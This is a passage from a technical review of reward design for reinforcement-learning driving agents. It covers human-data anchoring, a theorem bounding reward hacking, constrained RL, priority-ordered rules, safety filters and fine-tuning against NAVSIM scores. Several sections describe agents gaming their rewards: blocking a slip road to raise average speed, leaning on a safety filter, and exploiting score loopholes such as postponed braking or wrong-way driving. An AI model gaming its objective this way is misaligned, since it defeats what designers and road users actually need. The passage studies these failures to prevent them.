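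Small anchors are prone to this kind of overconfidence. The 2024 anchor had an average entropy of about 0.26 on unfamiliar drives, compared with 6.48 for a uniform distribution over 651 actions. When Chang and colleagues ran human-regularised PPO with its original set of actions, they had to set a minimum for the anchor's probabilities to keep training stable. They also tried both orders for that method and kept the human model first because it performed better. Their large reference model did not cause the same instability. This suggests putting the human model first when the anchor is small, and the policy first only when the reference model covers human behaviour well. The case for putting the policy first is less certain, because Chang and colleagues do not report trying both orders with SPACeR itself.

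### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues call their 2026 method *spiced self-play* because a pinch of human data changes the result. It uses the 2024 method on a much larger scale and adds a penalty of 1 for crashing or leaving the road. The agents trained for 20 billion steps, or 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on a consumer graphics card. During self-play they controlled every road user, including pedestrians and cyclists. Chang and colleagues replayed recorded pedestrians and cyclists in their main training runs, which makes it harder to tell how much of Chang's result came from the reference model.

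The table gives results for one car among recorded traffic. A safe arrival means reaching the goal without any collision or road departure.

| Training | Safe arrivals | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Anchor from 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Anchor from 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Anchor from 3 hours | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
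| Anchor from 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation, full dataset | 65.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of human data, and more data did not raise it further. The agents also far outperformed their anchor, which arrived safely in only 37% of drives.

The published at-fault collision rates for anchored agents differ slightly. The main results give 0.7% for 30 minutes of data and 0.6% for three hours, while the analysis of crash severity gives 0.6% and the analysis of path errors gives 0.7%. These differences are smaller than the margins of error, which are 0.2 to 0.3 points. More seriously, an appendix puts the rate for *unanchored* agents at 0.5–1%, which would remove most of the anchor's advantage. But the same passage says that these agents' rates among copies of themselves and among recorded human drivers differ by 1.5 points, so the 0.5–1% is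 probably their rate among copies.

With 30 minutes of data, the agent caused fewer collisions, but it left the road more often and was in more collisions caused by other cars, so safe arrivals hardly changed. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious the road departures were, since they could mean a wheel over a kerb or something much worse.

The extra road departures may come from the human data. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the recorded drivers' actions, rounded to the simulator's available options, the cars left the road in 1.2% of drives, close to the anchored agents' rates of 1.1–1.4%. Putting the human model first in the penalty would also help preserve such mistakes. Nobody has tested this explanation.

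### How severe the crashes were

Cornelisse and colleagues measured severity by the change in the agent's speed on impact, a good predictor of injury to the car's occupants. For two cars of equal weight, their formula puts this change at 0.55 times the closing speed. The risk of serious injury rises substantially above a change of 15 mph, which corresponds to a closing speed of about 27 mph (44 km/h) for such cars. The share of at-fault collisions above the 15 mph threshold fell from 23.3% without the anchor to 2.0% with it, and the largest change in speed halved, from 14.8 to 7.4 m/s.

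The percentages don't quite match the published counts of 213 and 62 collisions, but they match counts of 172 and 51, so the analysis may have left out some events. Those smaller counts would mean 40 severe collisions without the anchor and one with it. The reported average speed change for unanchored agents, 2.1 m/s, is also doubtful. If 23.3% of changes exceeded 15 mph and 61.6% exceeded 5 mph, the average must be at least 2.4 m/s. These discrepancies are too small to explain the fall from about 40 severe collisions to about one, but the exact percentages deserve some caution.

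The measure is also unsuitable for crashes with pedestrians. A 1.5-tonne car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 14 m/s changes speed by only about 0.7 m/s, or 1.6 mph. Such a crash would count as minor, although it could easily kill the pedestrian.

### What 30 minutes leaves out

An imitation model trained on the same 30 minutes caused collisions in 12.5% of drives. Even the imitation model trained on the full dataset, with 2,500 times as much driving, caused more than twice as many collisions as the anchored agents, although it scored higher on realism, at 0.755. The comparison of safe arrivals is less fair, because the self-play agents are given their destination while the imitation model continues from the scene and its recent movements.

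The 30 minutes of data cover only the recorded actions. For self-play, Cornelisse and colleagues also took maps, starting positions and goals from up to 50,000 Waymo scenes, or 125 hours of traffic, and the recorded goals carry some information about human behaviour. Agents anchored to 30 minutes of driving caused collisions in 14% of drives when self-play used ten scenes, compared with 0.7% when it used 50,000. A developer moving to a new city would therefore need little recorded driving for the anchor, but many realistic starting situations.

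Cornelisse and colleagues ran a harder test on the 200 scenes in which the car's path crossed other paths most often. They ran it once with traffic replayed from recordings and again with reactive cars that follow the lane centre and use a simple rule to keep a safe gap.

| Training | At fault, recordings | At fault, reactive cars | Safe arrivals, recordings | Safe arrivals, reactive cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
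| Self-play alone | 4.9% | 3.8% | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| Anchor from 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Anchor from 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| Anchor from 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% | 94.9% | 90.8% |
| Imitation, full dataset | 2.7% | – | 43.3% | – |

The anchored agents now caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of drives. Cornelisse and colleagues write that these agents still beat the imitation model by the same margin as before, but the imitation model's at-fault collision rate is similar, at 2.7%. The anchor's advantage over plain self-play also shrinks among reactive cars, where agents arrive safely about as often with the anchor as without it.

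Those reactive cars follow a rule, so they stand in for people no better than recordings do. No agent in these studies shared the road with a person who could respond to it, and Cornelisse and colleagues name this as an open question. The results show that anchored agents fit better into recorded human traffic. Testing them with people in a driving simulator, as Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggested in 2024, would provide more direct evidence.

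### Why anchoring limits reward hacking

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the best theoretical account of reward hacking. Designers choose a proxy because it correlates, in ordinary behaviour, with what they want. In normal traffic, for example, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. An agent breaks this correlation by moving into situations that ordinary driving rarely reaches, such as a car waiting indefinitely on a slip road.

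Their theorem limits how much damage this can do. Let π₀ be a base policy, such as a model of human driving, and let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under π₀. J and K are the average true and proxy rewards, with later steps discounted, and σ and τ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under π₀. For any policy π that does nothing the base policy never does,

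[J(π) − J(π₀)] / σ ≥ (1/r) · { [K(π) − K(π₀)] / τ − √((1 − r²)χ²) }.

The quantity χ² measures how far the agent's driving as a whole has moved from the base policy:

χ² = Σ μ(s,a)² / μ₀(s,a) − 1,

where μ(s,a) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in situation s taking action a, and μ₀ is the same for the base policy.

The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder. When both rewards are scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, the remainder has a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any gain in the proxy beyond that must come from the true reward.

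Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the agent raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the agent may have become worse than the base policy. For the same proxy gain, a designer can be less confident that the true reward improved when the agent's driving has changed more.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence because χ² rises more sharply when the agent departs far from the base policy. If the base policy stands still on the slip road 0.1% of the time and the agent does so 50% of the time, the χ² divergence is about 249 and the KL divergence is 2.8.

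### The motorway merge with an anchor

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on the motorway merge where Pan and colleagues had found automated cars blocking the slip road. Average speed was again the proxy for short journeys. They trained the base policy to imitate a standard model of human driving. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, in thousands, where values closer to zero are better.

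| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty on actions | −1.33 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

An anchored agent can learn something useful from a flawed reward. Training on average speed without a penalty made the result 25 times worse than the base policy. With an ordinary KL penalty on actions, training on the same proxy produced 70% of the improvement that the true reward did, and with the χ² penalty it produced 84%.

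These results use the best weight for each kind of penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. A designer who had that reward could train on it directly. But Laidlaw and colleagues report that the χ² penalty on situations and actions works over a wider range of weights, which would make guessing the weight less risky.

### When anchoring fails

The theorem covers a penalty on the agent's whole mix of situations and actions, but the driving studies penalise the difference in action probabilities at each step, which is easier to calculate. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in the true reward, because small differences in action can add up to a large difference in where the agent ends up.

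Suppose a person following another car has a 0.1% chance of moving too close in each tenth of a second, and stays too close after that. An agent does the same, but with a 1% chance. While the agent is at a safe distance, its penalty, the KL divergence between its actions and the person's, is only 0.014 per step. Once it is too close, it acts exactly as the human model would, so the penalty drops to zero. Over 30 seconds, the person spends 14% of the time too close and the agent 68%. The penalty averages only about 0.004 per step, although the KL divergence between the shares of time they spend at safe and unsafe distances is 0.78.

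This happened in another task that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, in which an agent doses insulin for a simulated patient. The true reward was −73.4 with the best KL penalty on actions, slightly worse than the base policy's −72.6, and −47.6 with a χ² penalty on situations and actions. The KL penalty on actions worked well on the motorway merge, so it can succeed in traffic, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

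A poor base policy also weakens the guarantee, because the theorem compares the agent with the fitted model of human driving, not with human drivers. The 30-minute anchor of Cornelisse and colleagues arrived safely in only 37% of drives, so a guarantee of doing no worse than that is weak. Their agents did well because they diverged widely from the anchor wherever the reward was clear.

The theorem also excludes any action the base policy never takes, which may include the evasive manoeuvre that would prevent a crash. It assumes that the agent's surroundings follow fixed rules, but in self-play the other cars are copies of the agent that change during training, so a correlation measured in human traffic may no longer hold among them.

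### A floor under human-likeness

In all these driving studies, the designer penalises departures from human behaviour and has to guess how large a penalty will give the right result. In *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control*, Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues (2026) instead trained racing policies to drive as fast as possible while keeping a score for similarity to professional drivers above a chosen minimum.

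The reward is the performance reward plus α times the style reward. Training should raise α when similarity falls below the floor and lower it when similarity is above the floor, so that the agent can prioritise speed. (If training minimises the published loss for α, it would do the opposite, presumably because of a sign error.) A designer no longer has to find a new weight for each car or track, but does have to choose the floor.

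Imitation matters here because racing teams want to test changes to a car's suspension or aerodynamics in simulation, with a policy in place of the driver. A policy that sets a fast lap by exploiting the simulator would produce misleading results, because no professional would drive that way.

Ju and colleagues also give the policy a human reference trajectory as an input. Professional drivers take different lines through the same corner, and an agent that imitates their average may follow a line that none of them uses. With the reference as an input, the agent can learn to reproduce each line. Another network predicts the next stretch of the agent's path and supplies look-ahead rewards, because entering a corner too fast may not cause trouble until seconds later.

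In a detailed simulator, the policies achieved competitive lap times and imitated the professionals more closely than the baseline methods. When Ju and colleagues changed the car's setup, the policies' driving changed in ways that matched the drivers' comments. This is a stronger check than a similarity score alone, because people who know the task judged the behaviour. But the similarity score is a proxy. Because α is a single number, it can keep average similarity above the floor while the agent drives one corner unlike any professional.

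## Taking safety out of the weighted sum

In a weighted sum, enough progress, comfort or human-likeness can make up for a collision. To avoid that, a designer can set a maximum collision rate, much as Ju and colleagues set a minimum for human-likeness. The designer can also rank avoiding collisions above every other goal, or add a filter that overrides dangerous actions while the car is driving.

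### A limit on the collision rate

Constrained reinforcement learning measures reward and cost separately for each policy. J_R is the expected return, which covers progress, comfort and whatever else the designer wants more of. J_C is the expected cost. If a drive with a collision has a cost of 1 and any other drive has a cost of 0, J_C is the collision rate. Training looks for the highest J_R among policies whose J_C is at most d, a limit the designer chooses.

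The usual method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Training changes the policy to increase L. In between, it adjusts the multiplier with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Suppose that the limit is 1%, η is 100 and λ starts at 0.

| Update | Collision rate | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100 × (0.05 − 0.01) = +4 | 4 |
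| 2 | 2% | 100 × (0.02 − 0.01) = +1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 100 × (0.004 − 0.01) = −0.6 | 4.4 |

By the third update the car collides less often than the limit allows, so the penalty falls and the policy can take slightly more risk. The maximum with 0 keeps λ from turning negative, because a negative λ would reward collisions.

The designer no longer has to guess a crash penalty, but the car can still learn to stay parked. An untrained car that crashes on 90% of its drives raises the penalty λ from 0 to 89 in one update. If the car then learns to stay parked, it no longer crashes, but λ falls by only 1 per update. It takes about 80 updates for λ to fall far enough that driving earns more reward than staying parked. Starting from a policy that already drives, as Knox and colleagues suggest, avoids most of this problem.

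At any moment of training, the policy still maximises a weighted sum, but the measured collision rate now sets the weight, λ. A limit of zero would not change this, because J_C − d could then never be negative and λ could never fall. Designers therefore allow a small positive rate, which the agent treats as an allowance. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to cross a grid scattered with lava, with a 1% limit on touching it. The rate of lava contact rose towards the limit during training, which they count as a success because the agent used its allowance to reach more goals. On a road, the same behaviour would mean colliding about as often as the designer permits.

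The limit also applies only to the average. If nine drives in ten are on quiet roads without collisions and the tenth crosses a difficult junction with a 10% collision rate, the overall rate is 1% and the policy complies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adds that such limits can still permit violations early in training and in traffic that differs from the training traffic. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to learn a separate multiplier λ(s) for each situation so that safety on quiet roads no longer offsets danger at the junction.

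The limit also doesn't cover anything the cost leaves out, such as abrupt braking when the cost includes only at-fault collisions, or a failure to move at all. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore reports a "frozen rate" for junctions, the share of drives that neither crash nor arrive within 25 seconds.

### Limits on a pretrained driving model

Girgis and colleagues also tested the method on driving. They took a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, trained it on recorded driving, then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning on about 11,000 more scenes. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several plans for the same scene and compares each plan's reward with the group's average. The main reward covered progress, time to collision, comfort and lane keeping. Three limits required the model to avoid at-fault collisions,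 stay on the road and drive in the right direction in 99% of scenes.

The table gives results on difficult real scenes from the second version of NAVSIM, where the car follows a four-second plan without correcting it. Progress is relative to a rule-based planner, and the last column is the average displacement error from the human path.

| Training | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Progress | Distance from human path |
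|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 4.7% | 21.1% | 0.84 | 2.5 m |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 9.2% | 33.9% | 0.95 | 7.2 m |
| Weighted sum, tuned weights | 6.8% | 23.5% | 0.89 | 3.5 m |
| GRPO with limits | 4.3% | 7.2% | 0.80 | 3.4 m |
| PPO with limits | 1.4% | 10.9% | 0.72 | 4.6 m |

With limits, GRPO cut road departures by two thirds but hardly changed the collision rate. PPO cut collisions by 70% but lost more progress than GRPO. Neither method kept collisions or road departures within the 1% limit, which training had enforced on other, mostly easier scenes.

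Both versions also moved away from the human path, though much less than the equally weighted sum did. With the equally weighted sum, the gap averaged 7.2 metres over four seconds, which would mean the cars drove about 3.6 m/s faster than the human driver if they differed only in speed.

In the second row, any gain in speed almost certainly didn't make up for the lost safety, even by the policy's own reward. The three safety scores fell by 0.25 in total. The fourth term in the weighted sum probably rose by no more than about 0.1, since it can't exceed 1 and the pretrained model's overall score suggests that it started near 0.9. One likely reason for the drop in reward is that GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group. When every plan for a scene is safe, only progress and comfort differ, and the division turns those small differences into a full-sized training signal. The results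 therefore reflect GRPO as much as weighted sums in general.

The same division can interfere with the multipliers. If training adds up the reward and the penalties before dividing, changing one multiplier also changes the effective weight of all the others. In one such run, the multiplier for leaving the road rose nearly to its maximum, yet the model still missed the target while its progress kept increasing. Girgis and colleagues instead scale each term separately before combining them. The model then got better at staying on the road within about 1,000 training steps. Around step 2,500, collisions became more frequent, and their multiplier rose sharply in response.

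Girgis and colleagues also tried using the benchmark's own score as the reward. The score falls to zero after any serious violation, much as CaRL ends a drive after one. With this reward, at-fault collisions rose to 10.3%. They attribute the rise to lost information, since a plan that barely clips the kerb scores the same as one that also hits a car.

### Rules in order of priority

Two constraints can be impossible to satisfy at the same time. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) gives the example of a simulated toy car that must limit its acceleration for comfort and brake for pedestrians. A car trained with equal priority on both constraints hit pedestrians in 14% of tests. Ranking braking above comfort reduced this to zero, even though the controller that the car learned to imitate collided 18% of the time.

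Censi and colleagues generalised this idea in 2019 with the *rulebook*, which consists of a set of rules, a number for how badly a drive violates each one, and an order of priority. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) defines drive x as at least as good as drive y if, for every rule that x violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. Some rules may have no order between them, so the rulebook may be unable to rank two drives. If the rules form a single list, the order of drives is *lexicographic*, like that of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first is the same.

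Suppose the list is collision, law, progress, comfort. For comparison, a weighted sum subtracts 100 for a collision, 10 for breaking a law, 0.5 for each second of delay and 1 for hard braking.

| Choice | Collision risk | Breaks a law | Delay | Brakes hard | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden crossing: drive on | 2% | no | 0 s | no | 2.0 |
| Hidden crossing: brake | 0.1% | no | 4 s | yes | 3.1 |
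| Gap in traffic: pull out | 0.002% | no | 0 s | no | 0.002 |
| Gap in traffic: wait | 0.001% | no | 60 s | no | 30.0 |
| Broken-down van: cross the solid line | 0.01% | yes | 0 s | no | 10.0 |
| Broken-down van: stay behind it | 0.01% | no | 600 s | no | 300.0 |

At the hidden crossing, the car brakes under the priority order but drives on under the weighted sum, because saving four seconds and keeping the ride comfortable outweigh a 1.9-point rise in collision risk. A collision weight of 160 would make the car brake under the weighted sum too, but if braking caused a longer delay, the car would drive on again.

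The priority order has the opposite fault in the other two situations. It waits a minute for a gap to avoid one extra crash in 100,000 attempts, and it stays behind the van for ten minutes because it ranks the law above progress. Most drivers would pull out rather than wait, and would cross the line to pass the van once the road was clear.

*Thresholded* lexicographic selection applies the priority order less strictly. In the version that *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes, the agent takes the rules in order and, at each one, discards every action that fails to meet a threshold. If all of them fail, it keeps the best. The remaining actions go on to the next rule. With a threshold of 0.5% collision risk, the car still brakes at the crossing, but both choices at the gap now pass, so the car chooses between them on progress and pulls out. The van case would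 need a separate exception in the law rule.

The paper concedes that the threshold "may be somewhat arbitrary". It can also create a loophole. A car that accepts a 0.4% crash risk at each of 100 junctions stays within the threshold each time but has about a one-in-three chance of crashing at least once.

If human-likeness is at the bottom of such a list, it matters only when two actions tie on everything above it, which almost never happens when risks are finely measured. The thresholds therefore determine how much room the car has to drive like a person. Designers can also use human judgements to set the order. *ScenicRules* (2026) swaps the priorities of rule groups whenever a swap brings the rulebook closer to people's judgements of which drive is better. But people may prefer drives that differ from their own driving, so agreement with their judgements does not measure human-likeness.

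### Ranked rewards at junctions

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) trained agents in CARLA to cross junctions without traffic lights. They ranked five aims: safety (no collision or road departure), low risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. The network predicts a separate range of returns for each aim. At every decision, the agent goes down the ranking, discards actions that do clearly worse on each aim, and treats differences within a set tolerance as ties. They added the tolerance because a strict ranking could keep the car stationary for a negligible gain in clearance.

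The comparison agent learned from a weighted sum of the same rewards. The table gives averages over three training runs. The agents were tested at three unseen junctions with traffic at 50%, 75% and 100% of the maximum.

| Agent | Collided | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 25%, 47%, 54% | 76%, 61%, 56% |
| Priority order in decisions only | 14%, 28%, 34% | 83%, 71%, 69% |
| Priority order in decisions and training | 18%, 31%, 35% | 81%, 72%, 69% |

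The priority order reduced collisions and increased progress. A larger weighted-sum agent, with as many outputs as ranked aims, still collided in 27–49% of drives, so extra capacity does not explain the improvement.

The agent that used the order only for decisions collided least, but in 3–5% of its drives it neither arrived, crashed nor left the road, presumably because it got stuck. Including the order in training removed nearly all of these cases but slightly increased collisions. Lowering the tolerance from 0.4 to 0.2 cut the collision rate from 51% to 35% in full traffic without reducing progress. The published tests stop at 0.2, so they don't show where excessive caution would begin.

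The 35% collision rate also shows that ranking has limits. The ranking applies to the network's predictions, so speed can't outweigh a collision that the network predicts, but speed can still decide between two actions that the network wrongly rates as equally safe. Abouelazm and colleagues did not measure human-likeness.

### Filters that override the policy

A run-time filter checks each action before the car carries it out and replaces any that it judges unsafe. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) can serve as such a filter. Abouelazm and colleagues had earlier used its worst-case gap formula as a penalty in their reward. When RSS is used as a filter, the car must respond in a prescribed way, such as by braking, if the gap gets too small. According to *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), the aim is to guarantee that the car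 never causes an accident, though it may still be involved in one.

The assumptions behind the formula largely determine how the car drives. Take two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Suppose that the one in front may brake at 8 m/s², while the one behind accelerates at 2 m/s² for a one-second reaction time and then brakes at only 4 m/s². The safe gap is

25 + 1 + 27²/8 − 25²/16 ≈ 78 metres,

or 3.1 seconds of headway. If both cars brake equally hard and the one behind doesn't accelerate first, the gap is 25 metres. A person driving with a headway of 1.5 seconds leaves 37.5 metres. Under the first set of assumptions the filter would keep braking until that gap had doubled, and would brake again each time another driver moved into the space.

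*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) acknowledges that extreme assumptions would worsen traffic flow and probably annoy other drivers, and proposes adjusting the parameters to local expectations. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) notes that a gap long enough for an icy hill is far too long for dry, flat tarmac, so a single worst case is unlikely to produce a car that people want to use. *SafeCast* (2025), a traffic-forecasting model, estimates the RSS parameters from how the surrounding vehicles have been moving. This gives more natural distances but weakens the guarantee, because a driver who has braked gently so far may still brake hard.

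### How a policy comes to lean on its filter

If the filter is active during training, the agent "learns an unsafe policy that acts in a safeguarded environment" (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*). For example, if the filter allows at most 1 m/s² of acceleration at a certain gap, a policy that requests 1.5 and one that requests 3 both get 1 and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the milder request. With a perfect filter, the agent also never receives the crash penalty. It may therefore drive straight at a queue of cars and leave the braking to the filter.

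A common remedy is to penalise the size of each correction. At 0.1 per m/s², the penalties for the two requests are 0.05 and 0.2, which gives the agent an incentive to stay within the safe range without correction. Markgraf and colleagues report that agents with proportional penalties often do better than those with a constant penalty or none.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it, but does not consider this a problem if the filter stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a robotics paper, calls it critical to use the same filter during and after training, because the policy then learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. For a car, this argument holds only while the filter's information is correct. If a sensor misses a pedestrian, the filter does not brake, and a policy that relies on the filter to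 brake may not brake either.

### Filters in driving tests

*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines a limit on expected cost with a filter. The cost rises when the car is about to collide, run out of ramp or merge into an occupied lane. The filter simulates each proposed manoeuvre five steps ahead rather than using RSS. If it finds a conflict with the predicted paths of other cars, it substitutes a safer manoeuvre. The table shows results from 400 test drives in dense traffic.

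| Version | Collided | Average cost | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither limit nor filter | 1.0% | 0.44 | 11.6 s |
| Limit | 0.3% | 0.23 | 12.1 s |
| Limit and filter | 1.0% | 0.02 | 12.3 s |
| Limit, filter and better value estimates | 0.3% | 0.02 | 11.9 s |

The filter cut the cost by more than 90%, but the cost measures much the same situations the filter checks for. The collision rates correspond to one to four crashes in 400 drives, too few to tell the versions apart. The delay was under a second, so this filter did not make the driving noticeably timid.

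In the title of Li and colleagues' paper, "human-aligned" means that the user's appetite for risk helps set the cost limit. They did not measure human-likeness. In their only comparison with a person, the person steered the car with keyboard arrow keys, and the agent merged faster.

Two papers from October 2026 add run-time checks to existing driving planners. *AutoAgent0* (2026) nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals on one set of simulated routes. But it stopped the car when it found no acceptable way around a hazard, so some drives that would have had a collision were blocked instead. On a second benchmark, it completed more scenarios but gave a less comfortable ride.

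*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports that its refinements lowered the number of collisions on 220 routes from 117 to 97. Because the cars also travelled further, the rate fell from 8.2 to 5.6 collisions per kilometre. Tests on the first 36 routes removed the safety check and the progress term, which gives the cars an incentive to move, one at a time. Without the safety check, the cars covered almost the same distance but collided 17 times instead of 10. Without the progress term, they collided twice but completed an average of 58% of the route.

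## Fine-tuning pretrained driving models against scores and learned rewards

A run-time check corrects a planner's output but leaves the planner unchanged. Many developers of camera-based planners now improve the planner in two stages. They first train a large model, often a vision-language model that already relates images to text, to imitate recorded human driving. They then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning against a benchmark score or a learned reward. Fine-tuning thus starts from a policy that already drives, as Knox and colleagues recommended. It can preserve human habits that nobody wrote into the reward, but it can also erase those habits if dropping them raises the score.

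### Four plans for one scene

The usual algorithm is GRPO, to which Girgis and colleagues added limits on collisions. If a simulator gives plan i in a group the reward Rᵢ, the plan's advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then shifts the probabilities as in PPO, but the group mean replaces the critic, so there is no second network to train.

The reward is often the PDM score from *NAVSIM* (2024). Its formula for a four-second plan is

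PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it only hits a static object, and 0 otherwise. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the road. EP is the car's progress as a share of the distance a rule-based planner could safely cover. TTC is 1 if the car never comes within about a second of a collision, and C is 1 if its motion stays within comfort limits. Leaving the road makes the whole score zero, but progress can make up for discomfort or a close approach.

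Suppose the model proposes four plans for following a slower car. All of them avoid a collision and pass the comfort check.

| Plan | On the road | Progress | Time to collision | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a normal gap | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.96 | +0.99 |
| Hangs back | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.83 | +0.65 |
| Follows too closely | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.58 | −0.03 |
| Clips the kerb | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.61 |

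The mean score is 0.59 and the standard deviation is 0.37. Training most strongly discourages the kerb plan, but it also makes hanging back more probable, because it favours any plan that scores above the mean. If the model later proposes the best plan twice and the kerb plan not at all, the mean rises to 0.83 and hanging back loses its advantage.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn tiny differences into large advantages, the problem Girgis and colleagues ran into. Four safe plans with progress of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87 differ in score by at most 0.0125, yet their advantages run from +1.34 to −1.34. *NoRD* (2026) measured the effect on the driving model it presents, also called NoRD. Plain GRPO brought the model to a score of 77.2 out of 100, and mostly improved scenes where it already did well and its plans scored alike. Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, brought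 it to 85.6.

### The score and its extended version

The PDM score is named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that used the same function to choose among its own plans. *FlowR2A* (2026) explains that the planner is now used only to set the scale for progress. The score does not compare a plan with what the human driver did.

The recorded drivers lose their 5.2 points on progress. They cover 87.5% of the distance the reference allows, which lowers the score by 5 × 0.125 / 12, or 0.052. An otherwise perfect plan with 95% progress would score 97.9. The score therefore rewards driving further than people do, as the DriveZero planner did. Another camera-based planner, from *Driving on Registers* (2026), scores 94.6, just below the human 94.8.

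*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the second version of NAVSIM, which uses an extended score. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the formula as

extended score = NC × DAC × DDC × TL × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·C + 2·EC) / 16.

The new factors DDC and TL measure whether the car drives in the right direction and obeys traffic lights. LK measures lane keeping, and EC (extended comfort) measures whether two consecutive plans involve similar motion.

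The test has two stages. In the first, the planner commits to a four-second plan in traffic that reacts to it. In the second, it receives synthetic camera views from places where the first plan might have taken it, and has to plan again from there. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the second-stage score is an average that gives more weight to views closer to the first plan's endpoint, and the final score is the product of the two stage scores. A planner that scores 0.9 in the first stage and 0.6 in the second scores 0.54 overall.

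The extended score also gives full marks on any rule that the human driver broke in the same scene. This avoids penalising a car for crossing a line to pass a parked van when the human did the same. But if the human briefly touched the road edge, a plan that leaves the road altogether also gets full marks for staying on it. A policy trained on this score therefore gets no penalty for breaking that rule in that scene.

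### What raises the score without better driving

The first version of NAVSIM uses log replay, so *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the score measures one plan against a fixed future, not a long drive among traffic that responds. The scoring also ignores some collisions that happen while the tested car is stationary, so a car that stops abruptly loses progress but may not be penalised if it is hit from behind.

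The four-second limit lets a plan postpone braking. If a car 80 metres from a stationary queue holds its speed at 15 m/s, it ends the plan 20 metres from the queue, still 1.3 seconds from a collision. The plan gets full marks for safety and more for progress than one that brakes early. Stopping in the remaining 20 metres would take 5.6 m/s², close to an emergency stop, but this braking isn't scored because it happens after the plan ends.

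Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, looked for differences in driving that the score doesn't capture. Comfort is scored as pass or fail, and only 0.14% of the plans they evaluated failed. On a set of difficult scenes, recorded drivers and two versions of one planner reached only about a third of the comfort limits on average, so a policy could drive much more harshly than people before its comfort score changed.

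The first version of the score also gives no weight to driving direction. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of plans that matched on everything scored, except that one plan in each pair drove against the lane direction, for 8.8 metres on average. The mean difference in score was 0.00002.

The simulator doesn't move the car exactly along the planned path. A controller steers a simplified model of the car towards that path, which smooths out sudden changes. When Zhu and colleagues removed more than 70% of the wobble from one planner's paths, the average score changed by less than 0.01. In one of their examples, a visibly oscillating plan scored 0.98, while the human driver scored 0.88.

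Because the score treats collisions and road departures as all-or-nothing, two almost identical plans can also score very differently. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had planners propose six plans per scene and picked the best using the true score. This raised results by 0.9 to 1.3 points without improving any planner. In one model, 42% of the gain came from the 1.2% of scenes where the best and worst plans were within a metre of each other but their scores differed by at least 50 points. Some papers report results chosen this way, and the gain exceeds the 0.83-point gap between the best earlier method and the fifth best.

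### What changed after fine-tuning

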